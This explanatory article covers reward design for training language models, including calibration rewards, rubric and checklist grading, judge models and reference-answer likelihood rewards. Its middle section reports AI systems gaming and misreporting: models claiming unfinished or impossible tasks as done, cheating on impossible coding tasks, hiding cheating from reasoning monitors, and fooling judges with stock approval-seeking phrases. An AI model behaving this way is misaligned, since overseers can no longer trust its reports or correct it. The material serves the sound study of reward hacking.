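Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), train a model to answer and estimate the probability that its answer is right, instead of using a threshold to determine when it should stay silent. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

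Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence the model states. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the outcome. A correct answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.64, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out as

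p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which grows with p, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the model's average reward is 0.09 if it states 30% confidence and −0.4 if it claims certainty.

Damani and colleagues considered whether a model might deliberately give wrong answers with zero confidence to keep the penalty small. The formula removes this incentive, because such an answer earns zero and an honest attempt with any chance of success earns more on average. Some other penalties would encourage it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty under the logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, has no upper limit. If that score replaced the Brier score here, an honest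 answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer. An honest attempt would earn more than a deliberately wrong one only if its chance of being right were above about 65%.

The extra term seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) compared training Qwen3-8B with RLCR and training it with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. Accuracy with RLCR was 55% on medical diagnosis, against 50% with ordinary rewards, 17% against 19% on questions with some of the relevant text removed, and 27% against 29% on programming.

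Puri and colleagues also extended the method to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. Given a patient's symptoms, the model might suggest tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. They report that the set of answers as a whole was better calibrated than with single-answer training. The accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 55% to 43% on diagnosis but rose from 27% to 48% on programming. This format suits fuzzy tasks that have several defensible answers.

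All of these rewards depend on c, so calculating them requires correct answers to the training questions. If a developer uses a grader's approval instead, the model learns to predict approval. In the worked example, a well-trained model would state 90% confidence in its plausible wrong answers and 80% in its correct ones, because graders accept them at those rates. The average rewards would be 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.8² = 0.64, so the wrong answers would have an even larger advantage than before. A calibration reward may still be useful on a fuzzy task if the model learns to report its confidence honestly on questions with known answers and also does so on the fuzzy task, but the developer would have to test this.

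### Overselling in recent models

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a heavy user of AI systems, described this problem in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. His account draws mainly on his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that they oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished large tasks when they hadn't. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. If he then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't.

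A second AI model, used as a reviewer, didn't reliably catch these faults. In Greenblatt's experience, the first model's report could lead the reviewer to judge the work complete. Attempts that involved cheating sometimes achieved less but got better reviews. If developers used similar reviewers to assign rewards, training would reinforce the cheating.

Greenblatt suspects that this is what happened. He calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks. He doesn't assume that the models have a coherent hidden goal. But he is one user reporting impressions instead of counts, and he notes that he tends to give the models unusually difficult tasks to work on alone for a long time. He also can't see how Anthropic trained the models. Other causes could contribute, such as a model hurrying because it is running out of room for more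 text.

He gives about a 70% chance that the specific problems he describes will shrink greatly within a year. But he thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

Developers have also measured how often models try to cheat on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time when the prompt didn't mention cheating and 12.5% of the time when the prompt discouraged it, according to a table from Anthropic's system card reproduced in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. Opus 4.6 had the same 45% rate by default, but its rate fell only to 37.5%. All the rates in the table are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per setting, so differences of a few points may be chance. The fall to 12.5% is too large to be chance, and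 it suggests that Opus 4.7 can often avoid cheating when asked to.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether models admit failure. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour. The two companies' figures can't be used to rank their models against each other, because a model can cheat on a test and admit it, or falsely claim success without trying to cheat.

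These rates are much higher than a user should expect in ordinary work, because impossible tasks are designed so that no honest answer can score highly. They are still relevant to training, where a developer may accidentally include a task that is impossible or far beyond the policy's ability. On such a task, only outputs that fool the grader can earn a reward.

In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gathers many more cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but finds mixed evidence on whether they cheat more often. The company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The same pattern appeared in a test called ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models, but in another test, SpecBench, more capable models cheated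 less.

Most of the documented cases concern code, where investigators can usually establish what happened. Cursor, for example, used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at one set of programming problems, and judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from looking up a known fix. A similar fault in a strategy memo would be much harder to prove, so the lack of documented cases on fuzzy tasks is only weak evidence that such faults are rare there.

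Some research that Rogero reviews suggests that models can also learn about the grader itself. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained copies of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to believe that the grading program rewarded something different from what the user wanted. As o3's original training progressed, the model increasingly favoured what the grader rewarded. Errors that the grader misses can become more common even if a model has learned nothing about the grader, but a model that can predict what its grader will miss should find them faster.

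The same selection can also favour cheating that evades detection. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of cheating. Rogero cites work in which researchers reduced the reward when the monitor detected cheating. The models sometimes learned to keep cheating while hiding it from the monitor, because the penalty applied only to cheating that the monitor could detect.

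### Why automated audits show improvement

In January 2026, Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that models had become much better behaved during 2025. His main evidence came from automated audits. An AI agent puts the tested model in a scenario, such as working for an illegal online shop or facing an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. A separate judge model grades the transcript. In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the Claude models released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

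Anthropic also added training examples and rewards aimed at reducing harmful behaviour by AI agents, which reduced the rate of that behaviour in its tests to almost zero. Leike thinks only a small part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests and behaving well for them, because when Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the model became both less aware and less misaligned. He couldn't make the same judgement about other companies' models.

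These audits mostly measure whether a model will do something recognisably bad when provoked. Greenblatt describes models that leave difficult work unfinished and present it as complete, which a judge model reading the transcript could easily miss. He and Leike both discuss Opus 4.5, and they may both be right. Leike himself calls the audits very imperfect, and warns that many current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what models produce.

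Later results also suggest that progress on one measure may not carry over to another. All Things How, a technology website, reports that Opus 4.7 scored modestly better than Opus 4.6 for overall misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's assessment, but cheated on impossible tasks at the same default rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that a monitor at OpenAI flagged about 1 in 400 coding tasks drawn from employees' real work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a higher rate than for GPT-5.5. In those tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. The rate counts only the behaviour that the monitor recognised.

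## Writing the criteria down: rubrics and judge models

When a grader gives an answer one overall mark, a confident tone or a neat layout can make up for a wrong conclusion without anyone noticing. Developers can reduce this risk by listing what a good answer needs and grading each item separately. Researchers call this list a rubric, or a checklist if each item is a yes-or-no question. A judge model usually does the grading, since each output may have ten criteria to check.

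### From prompts to rewards

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect prompts that resemble the ones the trained model will have to answer.
2. Write criteria for each prompt, with the help of experts or a language model.
3. Give each criterion a weight that reflects its importance.
4. Have a judge model read each output and mark every criterion as met or unmet.
5. Combine the marks into one number.
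6. Use that number as the reward in training, for example with GRPO.
7. Read some high-scoring outputs and revise the criteria if bad answers are doing well.

In the usual set-up, which *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge sees the prompt, the output and one criterion, and answers true or false.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of scientific ones. For each prompt, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, 7.5 on average. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

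One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood during the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but recommends starting with about 150 because correcting too quickly is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial, and up to 8 for showing the working and for stating and interpreting the patient's data. It takes off 1 point if the answer doesn't mention the risk of overcorrection.

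An answer that used the right formula and the patient's data but recommended giving all 780 milliequivalents at once would still earn at least 8 of the 22 points, or about a third, before the deduction. Its final score depends on how the developer combines the points.

### Combining the marks

The simplest reward is a weighted average. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, then

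r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight makes prompts with long and short rubrics comparable.

Suppose a model has to judge whether a study supports a claim. The rubric for its answers gives a weight of 5 to reaching the correct conclusion, 3 to citing evidence and 2 to structuring the answer clearly. A developer could also add a veto that sets the reward to zero whenever the conclusion is wrong.

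| Answer | Weighted average | With a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion, evidence and clear structure | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct conclusion only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong conclusion, but evidence and clear structure | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong conclusion, clear structure only | 0.2 | 0 |

With the weighted average, a bare correct answer and a polished wrong one both score 0.5, so training doesn't favour either. The policy may well learn to polish its answers first, because a clear structure looks much the same on every prompt while the correct conclusion changes.

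The veto fixes this but makes rewards sparse again. If the policy reaches the right conclusion 5% of the time, all eight outputs in a group will be wrong 66% of the time and all score zero, even if some cite much better evidence than others. Dash and colleagues use a milder rule in one of their methods. An output that meets every criterion earns the full reward, and any other output earns its weighted score multiplied by a constant. This widens the gap between complete and incomplete answers, but with a constant of 0.5, the two answers that tied at 0.5 would still tie, at 0.25.

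A veto also depends heavily on one judgement. Suppose the judge recognises a correct conclusion 90% of the time. The bare correct answer then scores 0.45 on average. The polished wrong answer scores 1.0 whenever the judge mistakes its conclusion for a correct one, so it has the higher average if that happens more than 45% of the time. A veto is safest on a criterion that the judge can check reliably, but on many fuzzy tasks the conclusion is the hardest part to check.

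Another option is to compare outputs on each criterion before adding the results together. GDPO, a method described in *JudgePanel* (2026), does this by normalising each reward separately. In a group of eight outputs, for example, one might be correct but bare, four wrong but polished, and three might meet no criteria. GRPO applied to the weighted average gives each of the first five an advantage of about +0.77. Normalising each criterion separately and then applying the weights gives the correct output +0.82 and the polished wrong ones +0.31, because correct conclusions are rarer in this group than clear structure. The drawback is that a trivial criterion would also gain influence if few outputs met it.

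Finally, the developer can give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single grade from 1 to 10. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, this worked better overall than a fixed weighted average, but the reasons for each grade are harder to see.

### What rubrics add to an overall grade

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For their main baseline, the same judge gave each answer an overall grade from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, which has 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. It scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

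A smaller experiment helps separate the rubric's effect from that of the reference answer used to write it. The researchers trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall grade | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
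| Rubric from human experts | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and a rubric written without one raised it by 8.1. A rubric written using the reference answer raised it by 12 points, about 4 more than the reference answer alone. This gain is smaller than the other two combined, so the two kinds of help partly overlap.

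Covering more criteria seems to have mattered more than weighting them. In a further comparison, the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important gave 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. The gain from removing the labels is small enough to be chance, but these results show no sign that weighting helped.

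GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge would also score higher on HealthBench. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of real improvement.

### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on everyday requests to chatbots. For each of 130,000 requests, a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used answers of varying quality from smaller models to write a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. It also gave each item a weight from 0 to 100.

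The same large model then graded pairs of answers from the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It scored each answer 25 times on each checklist item, and the researchers averaged the scores to reduce random variation. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a keyword appears, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. They kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

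| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge model, overall score | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model meets explicit requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare its answers to general requests with another model's. Checklists were the only method that helped on all four benchmarks and on IFEval. But the Skywork reward model did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too strong. Checklists seem best suited to requests that state several requirements.

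In one example, the same judge scored responses to a request for a Spanish translation of a greeting. Without a checklist, it gave 100 points both to a perfect translation and to garbled text in several languages. With a checklist that covered whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete, it gave the translation 95 and the garbled text 0.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the checklist scores were less accurate than the specialised reward models at predicting which answers people preferred. Yet training on the checklist scores produced a better policy for requests with explicit requirements. This is another case where a reward's agreement with human choices is a poor guide to how well it will work in training.

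Grading with 25 scores per item took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. Using five scores cut the time by more than half and kept most of the benefit, but the gains on the hardest requirements were less consistent.

### How good the checklist and the judge need to be

Dash and colleagues varied the checklist and the judge separately, using requests whose requirements a program could check exactly. They trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere that scored 73.9% on IFEval before training. The table gives its score after 200 updates.

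| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true list of requirements | 85.9% | 86.6% |

Training with the exact program check reached 87.2%. With the true list of requirements, training with even the smaller judge came within about a point of that, so most of the shortfall came from faulty checklists. The judge's quality also mattered, since training with DeepSeek-R1's checklists left the score at 73.8% when the policy's starting model was the judge.

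The researchers also measured the judges' errors on the starting model's outputs. When GPT-OSS-20B gave one overall verdict, it passed 48% of the correct answers and failed 66% of the flawed ones. The gap between the pass rates of good and bad outputs, J in the earlier formula, was 0.14. The same model graded much better when it judged each requirement separately, passing 87% of the requirements that an answer met and failing 72% of those it didn't, for a J of 0.59.

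These were requirements such as word limits and required keywords. A criterion like "the argument is sound" is harder to split into parts, and a judge that can't follow the argument may assess the parts no better than the whole.

Some tasks have both kinds of requirement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment that used fixed checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two as rewards worked better than using either alone.

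### Judges that reason before grading

A judge model can also work without a written rubric and determine the criteria itself. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents one such method, RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as reward model). The judge writes out its reasoning about an output before scoring it, whereas an ordinary reward model produces only the score.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. The graders saw no reference answers. To build the best judge, the researchers sampled 16 answers per problem from the policy for a separate training set and had GPT-OSS-120B label each one correct or incorrect. They then trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts.

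| Grader | Average score on five mathematics competitions |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| Best of three ordinary reward models | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B trained to judge other models' answers | 40.4% and 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B trained to judge the policy's answers | 43.4% |

Reasoning and the judge's ability both made a large difference. In one comparison, the judge trained on the policy's answers also produced better results than a program that checked answers to easier problems. Training with the program reached only 39.6%. Training on harder problems apparently helped more than grading easier ones perfectly.

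Judges trained on other models' answers became more accurate on those answers but no more useful to this policy. A judge has to recognise the mistakes the policy makes, and other models make different ones. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate computers, describes WebRL, which applies the same principle by training its reward model on the policy's own attempts. Some of the competitions have only 30 problems, though, so a gap of one or two points in the table could be due to chance.

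RLLM's advantage over ordinary reward models was less consistent on fuzzy tasks. The researchers trained the same policy on 1,000 real user prompts and had an untrained Qwen3-1.7B compare its answers. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% using the better of two reward models. On creative writing, it rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, slightly less than with one of the reward models. RLLM's lead was clearer on a set of difficult prompts, where it raised the win rate from 6.4% to 8.5% while both reward models lowered it.

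### Absolute scores or comparisons

For those open-ended prompts, the judge compared two answers at a time because relative quality is often easier to judge than absolute quality. Grading eight outputs individually takes 8 judgements. Comparing every pair takes 56, because the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer in a particular position. Picking one output at random and comparing the others only with it reduces this to 14. In the RLLM experiments, more judgements improved results on difficult prompts, but on other prompts they mostly stopped helping once the judge was comparing pairs.

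Absolute scores often fail to separate good answers from one another. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this by counting ties. If a judge gives six of eight outputs a score of 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. The policy can learn to avoid the two worst outputs, but it learns nothing about which of the other six is best.

Comparing a policy's outputs only with one another doesn't show whether they are improving over time. The best of eight bad jokes, for example, still wins every comparison. *Tournament Style RL* (ICML 2026) instead compares each output with a fixed set of reference answers. Before training, the developer collects answers of varying quality and ranks them. The reward is the share of reference answers that the output beats.

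With ten reference answers, an output that beats six earns 0.6, and one mistaken verdict changes its reward by only 0.1. This method produced better results than existing ones across four subjective tasks and two models. People who compared the outputs without knowing their source also preferred this method's, which is stronger evidence than a judge model's scores alone. Once the policy's outputs beat all the reference answers, they all earn 1, and the developer needs better references to tell them apart.

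### General criteria or criteria for each prompt

Rubrics written for each prompt generally work better than one list used for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics for individual prompts. A fixed list can't include details specific to one medical question, such as that the first dose of bicarbonate should be about 150 milliequivalents.

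How a developer obtains these criteria also matters. Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists based on the failures of sample answers with checklists that a model wrote from the request alone. The failure-based checklists led to a score of 75.3 on FollowBench, against 72.8 for the others, though the two were about equal on InFoBench. Bad answers reveal requirements that the request leaves out, which a model tends to miss when it sees only the request and repeats it as a list.

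General criteria are still useful as a safeguard. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, apparently because an overview could satisfy the checklist. They gave every checklist an extra criterion, weighted at the maximum, that the response should address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material and suit the context.

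### Letting a critic choose what to check

The criteria that matter change as the policy improves, because it stops making some mistakes and starts making others. A developer could revise every rubric by hand during training or automate the choice of criteria. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates it by training a second language model, called a critic, to find the criterion that an output is most likely to fail.

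The method suits tasks where an output is good only if it meets every criterion, such as a biography in which every fact should be right. If R(x, y, c) is 1 when output y meets criterion c for prompt x, and 0 otherwise, such an output is good only when the smallest value of R over all the criteria is 1. Checking them all may be slow or impossible, so the critic searches for one that fails. The policy and the critic then have opposite goals:

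max over the policy, min over the critic, of E[ R(x, y, c) ]

In each round, the policy writes several biographies of a person, and the critic names a claim in each that is probably wrong. An external validator compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns the reward, and otherwise the policy does. In a biography with 24 correct claims and 3 wrong ones, a claim picked at random would be wrong only 11% of the time. A good critic finds an error much more often, still using only one check.

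Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write biographies, using 120 people for training and 50 others for testing. In eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every claim during training gave 86.7% and took 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for their method. Training against a reward model gave 72.3%. The same tool checked claims in training and testing, so any of its errors that the policy learned to exploit would inflate these figures.

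They also used the method for programming, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. The method achieved the highest average scores in their comparison while using 9% of the training data.

In both tasks, a reliable outside check determines whether the critic is right. If the criterion were "the argument is sound", a judge model would have to decide, and the critic could earn rewards by finding criteria that the judge wrongly marks as failed. The method reduces the number of checks, but each remaining check still has to be correct.

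### Training the judge alongside the policy

A judge that stays fixed may become less reliable as the policy's outputs change. The developer can keep training the judge, but this creates a new risk if the judge and the policy are the same model. The reward can then rise because the answers improve or because the model grades them more leniently. Dash and colleagues used one model for both jobs, which avoids running a separate judge. The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 updates as it learned to approve almost everything.

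They largely prevented this by training the judging side on examples with known verdicts and on recent outputs where its repeated verdicts strongly agreed. They also penalised it for approving individual criteria on outputs that had failed overall. With eight verdicts per criterion, the policy reached 77.0% after 100 updates, a modest improvement on the starting score compared with the gains from separate, stronger judges.

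Whether a model can usefully judge itself seems to depend on the task. Qwen3-1.7B improved on mathematics when it graded its own answers, but Command R7B gained nothing on instruction following when its starting model was the judge. Language models are better at checking mathematics than at producing it, which may explain the difference. Training Qwen3-1.7B further as a judge of its own answers didn't improve the policy any more.

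### How policies exploit rubrics and judges

A rubric gives no credit for qualities it leaves out, so training can sacrifice them to gain points elsewhere. The example rubric with weights of 5, 3 and 2 doesn't penalise invented sources, so a policy that learned to invent convincing ones would earn the 3 points for evidence on every prompt. Adding a criterion that the sources must exist would help only if the judge could look them up.

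A policy can also satisfy the wording of a criterion without meeting its purpose. In the Spanish translation example, the program that checked the language gave the garbled text full marks, and only the judge model flagged it as nonsense. Criteria that name a visible feature, such as "explains the limitations", are easy to check, but a stock paragraph can satisfy them. A more demanding criterion, such as "identifies the limitation most likely to change the conclusion", would be harder to fake but also harder to grade.

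Sometimes a rubric's criterion is wrong. One question in Gunjal and colleagues' science data asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", but the rubric gives 4 of its 24 positive points for explaining what immulcifiers do. A model could lose those points by pointing out the mistake instead of treating the word as a real term.

The wording of pitfalls can cause similar trouble. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a mistake, failing to mention the risks, while the one in the solubility rubric states that the answer must not make a certain false assumption. Both have a weight of −1, so a judge that read them literally would deduct a point from answers that avoided the false assumption. In the experiments with weighted averages, Gunjal and colleagues gave all pitfalls a positive weight instead. This fixes the solubility item, but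 it would reward answers to the bicarbonate question for leaving out the risks.

Even with a perfect rubric, the policy may learn to influence the judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) studied this with a single general question, "Is the answer correct?" They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The policy was its own judge, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that it would answer yes.

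At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching the result of training with the correct answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer or declaring that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The judge model had a bias toward agreement, so it tended to accept such claims.

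When Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the policy and three models from other families, the reward became less erratic, but accuracy collapsed again. The policy learned phrases that got approval from most of the judges at once. A judge from the same family as the policy may be especially easy to fool, because it is likely to accept the same wrong answers, but these results show that adding judges from other families isn't enough.

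Judges may be harder to persuade if they gather their own evidence. The survey of computer-using agents describes ProRe, in which the judge has an agent inspect the environment to check whether a task is complete. SmartSnap instead trains the agent doing the task to collect screenshots as proof that it has done the work. These methods suit tasks that leave visible traces. Keeping judges reliable under prolonged training is still an open problem, according to the survey.

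Rentschler and Roberts found two remedies that did help. Stopping training when accuracy on separate problems began to fall avoided the collapse, though it left the judge as easy to fool as before. Showing the judge the correct answers to 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable throughout the long run, and with answers to 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

Both remedies require some correct answers, which were easy to get for school mathematics. The 1% result is encouraging for tasks where trusted answers are scarce, since an expert might supply a few dozen good ones. But the trusted answers behind that result came from the same kind of problem as the rest of the training data, and each solution could be checked against a single number. Disagreement with an expert's essay on a research paper is much weaker evidence that another essay is wrong.

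## Taking the reward from reference answers and later outcomes

Judges make mistakes, so some developers avoid scoring outputs directly. They instead reward the model for agreeing with a reference answer, such as an expert's answer to the same question, or with a later outcome, such as an event that settles a forecast a month after the model made it. Agreement with either is indirect evidence of quality, but the model can't change the reference answer or the outcome by sounding persuasive.

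### Scoring reasoning by the answer it leads to

Comparing a free-form answer with a reference answer normally takes a judge that can recognise the same idea in different words. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, a method that doesn't need a judge. The policy writes its reasoning about a question. The training program then puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go, and measures the probability the policy gives it. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable gets a higher reward.

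Write x for the question, z for the reasoning and a* for the reference answer. The reward is

r = π(a*|x, z) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the reference answer's n tokens, each given everything before it.

Suppose a question asks why a bridge collapsed, and an engineer's reference answer is "metal fatigue", which we can treat as two tokens. If the policy generates reasoning about decades of heavy traffic and then gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the reward is their product, 0.54. If it generates reasoning about a recent flood and then gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the reward is 0.09. Training makes the reasoning about traffic more likely.

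If only the exact wording counts as correct, this reward equals the average score from sampling answers and checking whether they match the reference, but it is less noisy. After the reasoning about traffic, 54% of sampled answers would score 1 and the rest would score 0, while VeriFree gives 0.54 every time. VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference answer, but weights this training by the reward, so poor reasoning contributes little.

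Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate model that checked answers against the references reached 65.9%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods performed equally well. All the reference answers were shorter than seven tokens.

### How the variants differ

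A single improbable token can make the product of token probabilities tiny. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five, but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR therefore uses the average, so an expert's unusual word choice lowers the reward less. It also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and skips prompts whose rewards barely vary.

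In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present JEPO, which samples several lines of reasoning and takes the logarithm of the reference answer's average probability across them. The reward for each line of reasoning is this figure minus the same figure calculated without that line. JEPO also trains the policy to write the reference answer after every line of reasoning, good or bad. Zhou and colleagues object that this could teach the policy to ignore its own reasoning. For example, if the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the policy still learns to answer 6.

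*NOVER* (2025) ranks the outputs by the perplexity of the reference answer, adjusted for the length of the reasoning, and uses only their order. Perplexity is low when the model gives the answer's tokens high probability on average. Reasoning that is both shorter and better than other attempts earns a bonus.

The table shows these rewards for the bridge example, assuming that the two lines of reasoning are equally long, that without reasoning the policy would give the two tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and that NOVER uses its setting for open-ended tasks, without the bonus.

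| Method | What it calculates | Traffic | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | Product of the token probabilities | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| RLPR | Average token probability, minus the average without reasoning | 0.25 | 0 |
| Log-probability | Logarithm of the product | −0.62 | −2.41 |
| JEPO | Logarithm of the group's average product, minus the same without this attempt | +1.25 | −0.54 |
| NOVER | Rank in the group | 1 | 0.5 |

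Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. The model averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a model trained with a checking model and 49.4% for VeriFree, which they reran. Replacing the average in the reward with a product cut the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

*NOVER* covers fuzzier tasks, including stories and questions about people's emotions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.3% on seven datasets after this training, compared with 38.9% after imitating the reference answers and 31.1% with no further training. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the open-ended answers. When Gemini also supplied the training reward on one dataset, using lenient instructions, accuracy fell from 20.7% to 3.8% because the model being trained learned to offer rough ideas instead of precise answers. Training with NOVER's reward raised accuracy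 on that dataset to 36.6%.

More recent methods try to get more detail from the reference. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability of the correct answer to tell apart outputs that a pass/fail check would score the same. P2S, which the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes, first has a model write chains of reasoning that lead to the known answer and keeps the best one. It then rewards each part of a new attempt for helping predict a later part of that reasoning.

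### Long reference answers

Good answers to fuzzy tasks are usually long, which affects which rewards work. Suppose a reference answer has 100 tokens, and better reasoning raises the probability of each from 0.80 to 0.85. VeriFree's reward, the product of these probabilities, rises from about 0.0000000002 to 0.00000009, so it is practically zero in both cases. The product's logarithm rises from −22.3 to −16.3, a difference the policy can learn from.

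*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared these rewards on mathematics problems with short answers and on proofs and everyday requests with long answers. Only the log-probability reward worked well on all these tasks. But on long answers it did no better than ordinary imitation, and the policy's reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Steps to preserve the reasoning made the results worse. The policy had in effect gone back to imitating the reference answers, which is a serious reason to doubt that this kind of reward teaches useful reasoning on fuzzy tasks.

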